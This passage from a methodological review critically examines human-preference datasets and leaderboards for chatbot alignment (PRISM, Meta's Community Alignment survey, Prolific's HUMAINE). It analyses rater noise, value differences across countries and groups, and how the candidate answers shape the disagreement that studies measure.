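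Statistical models can separate some of the other influences. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025), a reanalysis of PRISM, included separate terms for the person, the conversation and the chatbot, which adjusts for some people giving higher scores to everything. But the model can't show how an Australian would have rated the answers to a Briton's question, because no Australian in the dataset rated any.

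### Different people, same answer

Kirk and colleagues partly solved this problem by looking for people who happened to ask the same thing. They found 154 groups of opening messages that differed in little more than capitals and punctuation. The groups average 3.7 messages each and cover about 7% of all conversations. The three largest groups were greetings. In another group, 14 people asked whether God exists, half of them religious and half not.

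In 40 cases, at least two people had received exactly the same answer to the same message. The gap between their highest and lowest scores averaged 35 points. When a chatbot greeted eight people with an offer of help, their scores ranged from 21 to 100. In 44 other cases, one person received identical answers from two or more chatbots, and that person's scores differed by an average of 5.8 points, with a median of 1. Kirk and colleagues conclude that differences between people persist even when the dialogue is the same.

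The comparison with 5.8 points exaggerates the contrast. The identical answers nearly always appeared on the same screen, where participants could see that they matched and set the sliders equally. Participants would probably be less consistent if they rated the same answer again a few days later, judging by how often people in the study of stored memories changed their choices.

We can also infer little from the 35-point gap about which answers people would choose. If one person scores four answers 90, 80, 70 and 60, and another scores them 50, 40, 30 and 20, their scores differ by 40 points on every answer, but both would choose the first. The other answers on the screen could affect scores too, since a plain greeting may look better beside a garbled one, and participants usually saw different alternatives.

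Most of the exact matches were also greetings, which offer little to judge. Random slider settings would have produced an average gap of about 42 points in these 40 cases, not far above the actual 35. The wide gap may therefore come more from how people use a slider when nothing is at stake than from deep differences in what they want.

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) ran a later and better test, because they chose the prompts and answers in advance. They took 100 unguided PRISM messages, each with two answers, and had about nine Americans rate each answer in writing. A single rating had a reliability of 0.24, so only about a quarter of the variation in ratings reflected differences between answers that the raters agreed on. Averaging the ratings of about nine people raised the reliability to 0.74.

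Topic and model skill can't explain the other three quarters, since everyone in a group rated the same texts. The remaining explanations are how generously each person scores in general, personal taste and chance. The experiment can't separate these because nobody rated the same answer twice. Broukhim and colleagues also found that the outsiders' average scores were within half a point of the original askers' averages. Writing the question therefore didn't make people noticeably more generous, although the two groups could still have preferred different answers.

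None of this shows that the regions differ in taste. Of the 40 exact matches, 26 involved only two people, far too few to compare Africans with Europeans or believers with atheists. Kirk and colleagues also did not report whether the seven religious participants who asked about God gave different scores from the other seven. People clearly disagree about the same answer, but it is unknown how much of that disagreement follows national or cultural lines.

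### What people say they want

In the survey, nearly everyone wanted chatbots to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. Opinions varied much more on whether a chatbot should reflect the user's values, and the average rating was 54. The 332 people who added other wishes often contradicted one another. They asked for a chatbot that seems human, one that never pretends to be human, one that challenges their biases, and one that stops promoting what they saw as left-wing views.

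After each conversation, participants rated how well their chosen chatbot had done on the same qualities and how much each quality had influenced their choice. These two sets of ratings were strongly correlated, except for safety, but only weakly correlated with the preferences participants had stated in the survey.

Kirk and colleagues suggest several reasons. People may not know what will sway them, or may give the survey answers they think they should. Someone who cares about safety may have had six conversations in which it never came up, or may have considered none of the answers safe. Also, when almost everyone rates factual accuracy near the top of the scale, those ratings vary too little to predict much.

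The weak correlation is also between what people said they wanted in general and the reasons they later gave for a choice, both of which are self-reports. It doesn't establish whether people who said they valued accuracy chose more accurate answers, which would require checking the facts. The two later sets of ratings may agree closely partly because participants gave them one after the other.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared what people wrote in the PRISM survey with the reasons annotators gave for particular choices in another dataset, HelpSteer2. Words related to tone appeared in 25.5% of the PRISM survey answers but 3.6% of the HelpSteer2 reasons. Words related to fairness (11.5% versus 0.7%) and safety (10.7% versus 2.5%) were also more common in PRISM, while those related to directness were less common (8.3% versus 14.2%). These differences may arise because people asked about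 chatbots in general think of issues that rarely come up in a particular exchange. They are not evidence that individuals contradict themselves, since the two datasets involved different people and prompts.

### Style explains little of the scores

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether superficial features predicted the scores of 30,049 opening answers. Each extra 100 characters added 2.7 points, even though the chatbots had instructions to be brief. Ending with a question added 2.6 points. Phrases such as "As an AI language model" lowered scores by 2.3 points, and mentioning the model's name or maker lowered them by 3.6.

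Numbered or bulleted lists raised a response's score by 7.2 points, and line breaks lowered it by 10.8. Because a list normally contains line breaks, these figures together imply that a list would score 3.6 points lower than a plain paragraph of the same length.

All seven features, including refusals, explained only 6% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.06). Much of the remaining 94% is probably due to raters' generosity and chance, rather than content or personal values. If the reliability of 0.24 from Broukhim and colleagues applies to the whole dataset, even a perfect description of the answers could explain only about 24% of the variation in single ratings. Style would then account for roughly a quarter of what can be explained. This is a rough estimate, since the raters behind the 0.24 figure were all American and saw only unguided prompts.

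### A favourite chosen 45% of the time

In the American sample, the most widely chosen model received the top score in 45% of the conversations in which it appeared, averaged over participants. Kirk and colleagues note that this is less than half, even with only three other models to choose from, and conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone.

A model no better than its three rivals would win 25% of the time, or slightly more because some chatbots failed to respond, so 45% is a large lead even though it is less than half. If the three rivals are equally good, the Bradley–Terry formula extended to four options gives the favourite odds of about 2.5 to 1 against each, or a 71% win rate in side-by-side comparisons with no ties. That would be a lead of about 156 points on Arena's scale, six times the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026.

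The 45% figure also doesn't show how similar people's tastes are. Suppose all Americans agreed about every answer, but each chatbot did better on some prompts than on others. The best chatbot would lose whenever a rival wrote a better answer, and could easily finish with 45%. It would also finish with 45% if 45% of Americans always preferred it and the rest never did. In the first case the chatbot suits everyone about equally well, but in the second it fails most of the population.

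To distinguish these cases, researchers could check whether the same people keep choosing the same model. PRISM has too few repeats for this, because a typical participant saw 14 of the 21 models, each about one and a half times. Researchers could also ask many people to choose from the same four answers, which happened in PRISM only by accident. This would reveal different tastes only if the answers differed enough, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) tested other ways of generating them. A 2025 follow-up, which *PRISM-X* (2026) describes, took the more direct approach of giving the same people models tuned to their own ratings.

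### Who loses when one group chooses

In their last experiment, Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when a small group chooses one chatbot for everybody. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the American sample and selected the model with the highest average rating among them. They then looked up the ratings that model had received from the whole American sample, from women and non-binary people, from non-white people and from people under 45. They also drew groups of 100 made up of only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over. They repeated the draws many times to see how often each kind of group chose well or badly.

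Smaller groups more often chose a model that the population liked less. Groups of 100 men also made worse choices for the population than mixed groups of 100, which were at least as likely to reach any given level of average satisfaction.

All-white groups made choices that were better for the American population as a whole than those of representative groups, but worse for non-white people. This is presumably because an all-white group predicts the white majority's ratings with less noise, and the majority dominates the average. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have concluded that leaving out non-white raters was an improvement.

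The losses were probably modest, since the average ratings all fell between about 60 and 75 out of 100. The results were similar in Britain. They were also similar when the researchers counted how often people chose a model instead of averaging their scores, which matters because groups may use the slider differently.

However, the experiment's design favors mixed groups. The people who chose the model came from the same few hundred participants whose ratings measured the outcome. If a few women happened to give one model unusually high scores, a mixed group would be more likely to choose it, and those scores would also make it look like a good choice for women. A group of men would not benefit in this way. Testing the choice on people who could not have been in the choosing group would remove this advantage.

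The researchers only chose among 21 existing models. Training models on the feedback of different groups, which they didn't do, might produce larger or smaller losses. They also couldn't tell whether the groups had different tastes or had just asked about different things. If men asked more about sport and chose a chatbot that answered those questions well, women could get a chatbot less suited to their questions even if both groups judged every answer the same way. Recruiting more women would help in either case, but if the topics are the cause, a developer could also fix much of the problem by testing the chatbot on a wider range of prompts.

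## Values, country and the choice of answers on offer

PRISM could not show whether tastes differ between countries, partly because participants wrote their own prompts and so rated different answers. Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues at Meta avoided this problem with a survey that gave 15,000 people in five countries the same everyday prompts, with answers chosen to express different values. They first posted the results in July 2025 as *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted for 2026.

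### The same prompts, with answers built to differ

The polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample matched the population on age, gender, education and region. Participants saw 20 prompts drawn at random from a pool of 60, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Are leather jackets still cool?", and chose one of four short answers to each.

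Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote all the answers. One was its default answer, with no instruction except to keep it short. For the other three, Zhang and colleagues asked the model for several answers that took different positions on a value. They picked three by hand, usually one from each end of the scale and one they labelled "balanced".

About 70% of the prompts tested values on one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason, individual choice and social change. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which emphasise autonomy, diversity and a say in decisions. The remaining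 prompts tested views on gender roles or on the individual and the group.

The researchers designed the survey to bring out disagreement. They focused on these two scales because preferences had seemed to vary most along them in a smaller study of about 200 people per country. For each prompt, they also favoured the scale that produced the most distinct answers. This is a sensible way to test whether people can disagree about everyday answers, but it can't show how often they disagree about the answers chatbots normally give.

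### One person's score

A secular-rational or self-expression answer counts as 1, a balanced answer as 0.5, and a traditional or survival answer as 0. A person's score on each scale is the average of the answers they chose. The main analysis leaves out every prompt on which they chose the default.

Suppose someone sees seven prompts on each scale and picks the default answer on four of the seven, which leaves three answers to score per scale. On the first scale, they choose the traditional answer about the Normans (0), the secular-rational answer about how the universe began (1) and the balanced answer about skipping exercise when tired (0.5). Their score is 1.5 divided by 3, or 0.5. On the second, they choose the survival answers about changing a flat tyre and keeping a budget (0 each) and the balanced itinerary for New York (0.5), for a score of 0.17. Choosing the self-expression answer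 about the tyre would have raised that score to 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues plotted each person's two scores against each other. In every country, the scores formed a single cloud centred near "balanced", with many people in each of the four quadrants. They conclude that people within each country differ substantially in the values they prefer in an answer.

### How much spread chance would produce

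A score based on three choices will vary a lot even if people have no lasting differences in taste. Someone who picks at random among the three value-based answers has an expected score of 0.5, and each choice has a standard deviation of about 0.41. Averaging n choices divides that standard deviation by the square root of n.

The two scales split roughly 42 of the 60 prompts about equally, so each person saw about seven prompts per scale. The table shows the estimated number of choices left after removing the defaults, assuming that people picked the default equally often on all kinds of prompt.

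| Country | Default chosen | Choices left per score | Standard deviation from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 2.7 | 0.25 |
| Italy | 53% | 3.3 | 0.22 |
| France | 51% | 3.4 | 0.22 |
| Brazil | 45% | 3.9 | 0.21 |
| India | 35% | 4.6 | 0.19 |

These are large spreads on a scale from 0 to 1. If people made three random choices, 37% would score below the middle, 26% exactly in the middle and 37% above it. On two such scales, about 14% would fall clearly inside each quadrant. If everyone in a country chose at random, the results would therefore look much like the survey's, with one central cluster and many people in every quadrant.

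People surely differ in their values, and some of the spread probably reflects that, but the plot can't show how much. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether each person's score on half of their prompts predicts their score on the other half, which would be a simple test.

### What the 41% measures

The researchers also had 21 models write their own answers to the same prompts. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive, than the balanced answer people had seen. On the English answers with known labels, it was right 80% of the time on the first scale and 89% on the second. The 21 models, which included GPT-4o itself and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now outdated.

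In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. The models mostly stayed there in French, Italian and Portuguese too, but in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. The paper calls this an "algorithmic monoculture" and reports that the English answers align with only 41% of people's scores.

The models' shared lean is too consistent to be chance, but the comparison makes them look more tightly clustered than they are. Each model answered every prompt, so its score averages about 21 answers per scale instead of three. If the models' answers varied as much as random choices, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.09, roughly a third of the figure for Americans.

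The 41% is also weaker evidence than it seems. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each scale and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. If those lowest scores were about 0.5, roughly 63% of people choosing at random would reach the threshold on each scale, and 40% would reach it on both. The published figure is close to what we would expect if nobody had any preference among the values, so it doesn't show that the other 59% want answers that express different values from the models'.

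### The answer most Americans picked

Americans chose the default in 61% of cases, which leaves an average of 13% for each of the other three answers. The main analysis therefore omits the Americans' most common choice, an ordinary model's default answer. Their preference for it fits poorly with the idea that such answers fail most people.

However, the default may have won because it was more useful. For the flat tyre, a driver who picked the default probably wanted its instructions for loosening the nuts, raising the car and fitting the spare. The survival answer was introduced as a step-by-step guide but gave no steps, and the self-expression answer described changing a tyre as potentially meditative.

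Usefulness and style can also affect choices among the other three answers. When the user asked for keyboard shortcuts, the survival answer listed three, while the self-expression answer listed none and contained a question about what kind of workflow the user wanted. The secular-rational answer about the Normans described them as a "historically contingent group of medieval social actors", so someone could well prefer the traditional answer because it was easier to read. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have judged on grounds other than values and might have judged answers to their own questions differently.

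The researchers left out the default answer because it usually resembled one end of a scale, so including it often gave participants two secular-rational or two self-expression answers to choose from. When they put it back, scores moved towards self-expression, although many people still fell on the survival side. Scores on the traditional scale remained balanced.

That last result is puzzling, because the appendix usually labels the default secular-rational on prompts that test the traditional scale. If Americans chose it 61% of the time on those prompts, their scores should have risen well above the middle. On some survival prompts, including those about public speaking and keyboard shortcuts, the default has a label from the other scale. It is unclear from the paper how the researchers scored these cases.

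### Small differences between countries

Zhang and colleagues found similar distributions on Inglehart and Welzel's scales in all five countries, although the scales are known for separating countries. They suggest that this is because the prompts were about everyday, non-political matters. The original scales drew on questions about God, abortion and national pride, which people may answer very differently even if they agree on everyday matters such as how to redecorate a living room.

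Chance is less likely to explain this similarity between countries than the spread within them. Individual scores are noisy, but the average of 3,000 of them is accurate to about 0.01. If Indians strongly preferred more traditional answers than the French did, their averages should have differed visibly. On these prompts, a person's country is apparently a weak predictor of which of the two scales' values they prefer. The survey can't tell us whether the same is true for prompts about religion or politics.

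The rate of choosing the default differed much more, from 35% in India to 61% in the United States. Careless answering would lower the rate towards the 25% expected from random choice among four answers. But it seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because about 70% of Indian choices would have had to be random, assuming the rest matched American choices. Indians may have liked the value-based answers more, or the default may have been less appealing in Hindi. Half of the Indian participants read the answers in English, so comparing them with those who read Hindi could help separate these explanations, although people who choose English may differ in other ways.

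### Similar answers hide disagreement

People can express a preference only if the candidate answers differ in that respect. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, both groups have to choose on other grounds, such as warmth or length, and their votes contain no information about religion.

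The researchers measured how often a set of four answers included at least one that expressed a given value. When they drew four answers independently from the same model, 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival answer, averaged across models. If every prompt were alike, the 15% rate would mean that a single answer had a 4% chance of being traditional. A set would then need about 23 independent answers to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one.

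Making each model's choice of words more random did not reliably help. Asked four times to respond to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o began every reply with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

Asking a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values, worked much better. Given this instruction, GPT-4o offered to chat in one reply and suggested spending five minutes on the task in another. Sets included a traditional answer 60% of the time and a survival answer 53% of the time. The paper calls this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

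The answers on offer can greatly change the measured disagreement even when what people want stays the same. Suppose 40% of people choose a traditional answer whenever they see one, and the rest never do. If 15% of answer sets include one, traditional answers will make up 6% of all choices. If 60% include one, they will make up 24%.

The two figures measure different things, so neither is the true level of disagreement. Deliberately varied answers are better for discovering what people would choose if chatbots offered more variety, while independently drawn answers are better for measuring how much users disagree about what chatbots already write. A study that reports high or low disagreement therefore needs to say how it produced the answers.

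### Training on varied answers

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether more varied answers also make it easier to train a model towards particular values. They used the opening prompts from PRISM with three kinds of candidate answers, and had GPT-4o pick the answer in each set that best expressed a chosen value. They then trained two Llama models on those choices and had GPT-4o again compare each trained model's answers with the original model's.

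The table shows win rates for the smaller Llama model after training with direct preference optimisation, a common method of preference fine-tuning. Ties apparently count as half a win.

| Value | Four independent answers from one model | PRISM's original answers, from 21 models | Four deliberately varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
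| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The varied answers did best in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, training method and model, so using one model with a better instruction was more effective than collecting answers from 21 models. Fine-tuning on PRISM's answers towards survival values still produced win rates of 60% to 65%, a modest effect but clearly above chance. The paper's claim that standard methods cannot learn these values from PRISM's answers is therefore too strong.

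These experiments used no human preferences. GPT-4o supplied the training choices and the final verdicts, and in one method it also scored the model's answers during training. The researchers defend using the same judge throughout by saying they wanted to know whether training could recover a consistent preference from the data, even if the judge sometimes misread a value. That is a fair test of the data, but it doesn't show that people with traditional values would like the resulting models.

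The trained models may have learned to announce a viewpoint as well as express it. After training on varied answers, one began its gardening advice with "For the Traditionalist", and others used "For the Budget-Conscious". A judge looking for traditional values could easily reward such a label, though a person might find it odd. When the researchers later collected answers for human raters, they told the model to leave out such openings.

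### Many people judging the same answers

That later collection became Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Each person chose the best of four answers, first for prewritten prompts and then for prompts of their own. In the first turn, three answers were deliberately varied and the fourth was Llama's default. The typical participant made 67 comparisons, and two thirds of all comparisons are in languages other than English.

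At least 10 people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, which is the most useful feature for studying disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that preference datasets should publish each rater's choices, because a pooled label is the same whether nearly everyone agreed or the raters were almost evenly split.

An analyst could calculate how often two raters chose the same answer to each prompt, which would be 25% of the time if everyone picked at random. The analyst could then compare pairs from the same group with pairs from different groups to see whether, for example, people with similar politics agree more often. Ten votes give little information about any one prompt, since an answer that half the population prefers could easily get anywhere from two to eight votes. But averaging over thousands of prompts should make even small differences between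 groups detectable.

Comparing countries is harder. Llama generated only 1,146 prewritten prompts in English, and professionals translated them, so the figure of 2,582 must count translations separately. Among the national groups, only Americans and the Indians who worked in English could therefore have judged identical text. The prewritten prompts also excluded politics, health and human rights, where values might matter most.

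The participants are less representative than those in the survey. All of them had to know some English, and 77% of the Americans had completed post-secondary education or higher. In India, 69% were men and 74% were under 35. The researchers provide smaller samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used the dataset to test whether people favour answers that agree with the user. Among American raters, this depended on the type of claim the user made. When users made factual claims that the researchers classed as invalid, the chosen answer was more agreeable than a rejected one in 29.3% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.2%. When users made contested claims about themselves, the chosen answer was more agreeable in 20.2% of pairs and less agreeable in 34.5%.

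These results are less certain than they would be with 375 and 267 independent pairs. Each choice among four answers produces three pairs, so the pairs probably come from only 125 and 89 choices. If the three pairs from each choice tend to have the same result, the margins of error could be as large as 12 and 15 points, which is wider than the gaps. The analysis also measures people's average preferences, whereas the overlapping judgements could show how much people disagree about the same answers.

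## Age, ethnicity, politics and the question put to the rater

Zhang and colleagues found that a person's country did little to predict which values they would prefer in an answer to everyday prompts. HUMAINE, a leaderboard from the company Prolific, is used to study differences between people in the same country. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports how 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 chatbots, and how the rankings varied with the raters' age, ethnicity and politics. Each rater answered five questions about the same pair of conversations, so the study can also show how much a ranking depends on the question.

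All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to study participants. Their conclusion that developers need ratings from representative samples is also a reason to buy the company's product. The size of the differences between groups therefore matters more than their existence.

### One conversation with two chatbots

Participants chose a topic and typed into a single box, which sent every message to two unnamed chatbots at once. After at least three turns, they could pick the better chatbot or call a tie. The median conversation had six turns, far more than the conversations behind most Arena votes.

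Both chatbots receive the same messages, so neither gets easier questions, but every follow-up has to suit both. If only one chatbot asks where the user lives, "Leeds" will make no sense as a reply to the other. Participants also watched the answers appear in real time, so some may have voted for a chatbot because it was faster.

Prolific recruited from 22 overlapping groups: three age bands (18–34, 35–54, and 55 or over) and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political groups in the United States and five in Britain. Within each group, an algorithm favoured pairs of chatbots that seemed close in skill, because one-sided matches add little information. A strong chatbot therefore tended to face other strong ones, so its raw win rate would understate its quality.

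### From votes to group scores

Petrova and colleagues convert the votes into scores with an extended version of the Bradley–Terry model. Each chatbot has a base score, θ, for each question. Each group then has an adjustment for each chatbot, which is positive if the group likes that chatbot more than average. For a White Labour voter aged 60, the formula adds up the chatbot's adjustments for those three groups to give a total, u. Chatbot A's advantage over chatbot B is then:

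η = (θ_A − θ_B) + 0.58 × (u_A − u_B)

The factor of 0.58, or 1/√3, keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one. To allow for ties, the formula includes a number ν, which is larger for questions where people often call a tie:

P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^−η / Z

Here Z = e^η + e^−η + ν, which makes the three probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose A's base score is 0.15 higher than B's and ν is 0.22, which makes about 10% of comparisons ties. A rater with no adjustment for either chatbot would pick A in 52% of comparisons and B in 38%. Now suppose people over 55 have an adjustment of −0.2 for A and +0.1 for B. A's advantage falls to about −0.02, and they pick A 44% of the time and B 46%. This puts B ahead of A, although only about 8% of the votes have moved.

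The last step is to weight the adjustments to match the census. If people over 55 make up 40% of adults, their adjustments get a weight of 0.4, however many of them took part. A chatbot's published score is its expected number of points from one match against each of the other 27, with a point for a win and half a point for a tie. The weighting corrects the mix of ages, but 60-year-olds who take paid online studies may still differ from other 60-year-olds.

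The formula also assumes that traits add up, so that being over 55 has the same effect on a Republican as on a Democrat. Petrova and colleagues checked this by comparing how often different combinations of groups called a tie with what the additive formula predicted. The rates differed from the prediction by at most 2 points in the United States and 8.5 points in Britain, where some combinations were very small (26 observations for Black supporters of Reform UK). However, tie rates measure only how often people choose a winner, so the check can't rule out that older Republicans have unusual favourites.

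### Age and rank

On average, a chatbot's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places. The average shift was 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral-medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's gemini-2.5-pro ranked higher among older people than younger ones, and came first in the older groups in both countries.

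Magistral-medium fell in both the British and American samples. Because the samples were separate, this is better evidence than a fall in one, although the researchers presumably chose this model because its fall was so large. Prolific also recruited similar numbers for each group, so chance should have affected the results for age, ethnicity and politics about equally, which makes it more credible that age matters most.

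The size of the gap between age and the other traits is less certain. The statistical method shrinks adjustments towards zero, especially for traits with no clear pattern. This protects against noise, but it also widens the contrast between traits with moderately clear patterns and those with faint ones. The order of politics and ethnicity means very little. In Prolific's *HUMAINE*, an earlier write-up covering 27 chatbots, ethnic groups disagreed more than political groups did.

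Participants chose their own topics, as in PRISM, so the age difference may reflect the topics each age group chose rather than their taste in responses. GPT-4.1 classified 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking, and the most common subjects were health (12.9%) and sport (8.8%). Prolific listed studying how topics and demographics interact as future work.

The top of the table was much more stable. Gemini-2.5-pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 chatbots. That is the probability that it ranks first for the population as a whole, not the share of people who preferred it. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat-v3-0324 was a clear second, but the ranges for the next three chatbots overlapped, and many further down were statistically indistinguishable. In an earlier write-up, Prolific said the group differences were "not large enough to fundamentally alter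 the top-level rankings". The later paper concludes that one leaderboard is insufficient. That conclusion is easier to defend for a company with mostly young users than for one that wants a single chatbot for the general public.

### What a place is worth

Petrova and colleagues report the group differences as ranks, which don't show how much the votes differed. A later update to the leaderboard allows a rough conversion from ranks to win rates. Bhatia (2026), in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra entered in 27th place out of 54 that July. Its modelled win rate was 43% against the chatbot in 11th place and 57% against the one in 36th, apparently with ties split or left out. A 7-point difference from an even match therefore covered 16 places up the ranking and 9 places down, or between 0.4 and 0.8 points per place.

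The paper ranked about half as many chatbots. If they covered a similar range of quality, the difference in win rate between neighbouring places was about twice as large, and a shift of 2.8 places would be roughly 2 to 4 points of win rate. This estimate is rough because it uses the spacing of a newer set of chatbots and applies best to the middle of the table.

Differences of that size are hard to measure within a group. Each group provided between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so a typical chatbot appeared in about 130 to 190 of them. A raw win rate from that many comparisons has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points. The statistical model narrows this margin by using data from other groups, but each chatbot's rank within a single group should still come with a range.

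Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 51 chatbots and 50,769 votes that each had a clear winner, with data up to June 2026. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in Britain. Given the spacing between ranks above, these differences amount to about 1 to 3 points.

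The same report states that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge. Prolific based this figure on how much raters wrote in their comments and whether their answers to the specific questions agreed with their overall choice. Neither measures which chatbot they preferred, so the 1% is not direct evidence that preferences are similar across groups. Still, Prolific is right that a weak tendency in individuals can move a chatbot several places in a group's ranking when neighbouring chatbots are nearly equal.

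By June 2026, Gemini-2.5-pro had dropped to fifth, behind three newer Google models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The three GPT-5.6 models added in July did not change the top of the leaderboard. Bhatia warns that the roughly 1,100 comparisons for each new model are enough to place it in a tier but not to determine its exact rank. The same caution applies to Terra's average rank, which was 24th across American groups and 27th across British ones.

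### Five questions about the same conversation

After each conversation, participants said which chatbot was better, or called a tie, on four specific questions:

- task performance and reasoning
- communication style and presentation
- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness, meaning how smoothly the chatbot handled the conversation
- trust, ethics and safety

The raters then chose an overall winner. The texts and raters were the same for all five rankings, so differences between the rankings can't come from different topics or people.

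Some chatbots' ranks depended heavily on the question raters were asked. Grok-3, from xAI, came second on task performance but eighth on both style and fluidity. Magistral-medium came second on fluidity, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust. The paper's results section ranks gemini-2.5-pro first on every question, but its discussion section ranks DeepSeek first on style.

In 199 conversations that compared Terra with the related model Sol, Terra won 74% of the votes that weren't ties on task performance, 71% on fluidity and 61% on style. Changing the question changed Terra's share by up to 13 points, but Terra won on all three. People called ties on different questions, so each percentage covers a slightly different set of raters.

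Terra's overall rank of 27th was much closer to its rank for style (29th) than to its rank for task performance (14th). Bhatia suggests that when both chatbots handle an everyday task competently, people decide by how the conversation feels. About four in ten votes on task performance end in a tie, which fits that explanation but doesn't establish what the raters were thinking.

People often gave similar answers to all five questions. In Prolific's 2026 analysis, a single factor accounted for 65% of the variation in the answers, a pattern psychologists call a halo effect. In about 42% of decisive votes, the specific answers favoured the overall winner, with at most one tie. In another 41%, some favoured the winner and the rest were ties. In the remaining 17%, at least one answer favoured the loser.

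The pilot study for HUMAINE had already found this overlap between task effectiveness and reasoning. In the study, 514 Americans completed six everyday tasks with different chatbots and rated the experience on 30 scales. When the researchers modeled the two qualities separately, the estimated correlation between them was 1.006, above the maximum possible value of 1. Participants had in effect treated them as the same, and the researchers combined them into one question.

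Asking one person all five questions may have increased the overlap, since someone who has just praised a chatbot's reasoning may feel obliged to choose it overall. The five questions may also have made people think about qualities they would otherwise have ignored. An experimenter could separate these effects by showing the same conversations to several groups of outside raters and asking each group only one question.

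Prolific also tried to predict people's overall choices from features of the conversations and was right about 66% of the time at best, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This measures something different from the 65% in the factor analysis, which is the share of variation that five answers have in common, though Prolific suggests that the closeness of the two figures is probably not a coincidence. Prolific had not yet asked people to repeat a comparison, so nobody knows how many of the wrong predictions were due to raters' inconsistency. If HUMAINE's raters were as inconsistent as those in the study of stored memories, the highest possible accuracy would be about 80%.

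### Why most people called a tie on trust

The tie rate was 10% for the overall winner and 65% for trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues say that chatbots may have become similarly safe, or that open-ended conversations may be a poor way to judge safety. Prolific's earlier write-up gives a simpler version of the second explanation, which is that the question may not have applied in many conversations.

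The subjects people discussed support the second explanation. A chatbot seldom has a chance to behave unethically in a conversation about football or a recipe. Prolific later found that cases where the verdict on trust contradicted the overall choice were concentrated in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion. People therefore seem able to tell chatbots apart on trust when the subject makes it relevant. Comparing the tie rates for health and sport would test this more directly.

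The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it combined reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety, and a rater might think one chatbot more reliable and the other more careful. Many participants also had no easy way to check whether a factual answer was right.

So many ties make the trust ranking much less certain. The study collected about 24,000 answers to each question, but while roughly 21,600 were decisive for the overall winner, only about 8,400 were for trust. Ties also bring the scores closer together. A chatbot that wins 60% of decisive votes earns 59% of the points when 10% of comparisons are ties, but 53.5% when 65% are. Magistral-medium's twelfth place on trust is therefore much weaker evidence than its second place on fluidity.

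Older participants called more ties. Ties on the overall winner rose from 9.7% among people aged 18–34 to 12.5% among those 55 and over, and ties on task performance rose from 32% to 39%. Ties on style stayed between 17% and 20% at all ages. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people find it harder to tell chatbots apart on usefulness, but older people may also have asked questions that both chatbots answered equally well.

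### Different groups disagree about different qualities

The effect of a rater's background can depend on which question the rater is asked. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers on five qualities. The prompts all concerned gender, and the answers came from an older open model without safety training. Everyone rated answers from the same fixed set, so differences in what people chose to ask about can't explain the results.

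The table shows the statistically significant group differences. The percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings and probably refer to the odds of a higher rating. The last column converts them on that assumption, starting from a 50% chance.

| Quality rated | Groups compared | Reported difference | 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men vs women | 18% lower | 45% |
| Stereotypical bias | Men vs women | 20.9% lower | 44% |
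| Helpfulness | Aged 51–60 vs 18–30 | 40.6% lower | 37% |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives vs liberals | 27.9% higher | 56% |
| Sensitivity | Black vs White raters | 58% higher | 61% |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives vs liberals | 27% higher | 56% |
| Emotional awareness | Black vs White raters | 44% higher | 59% |

Age significantly affected only ratings of helpfulness, while politics and ethnicity affected ratings of sensitivity and emotional awareness. A study of helpfulness alone could therefore lead to a different conclusion about which groups a developer needs to recruit than a study of toxicity alone. HUMAINE could not have found the gender differences because gender was not one of its traits.

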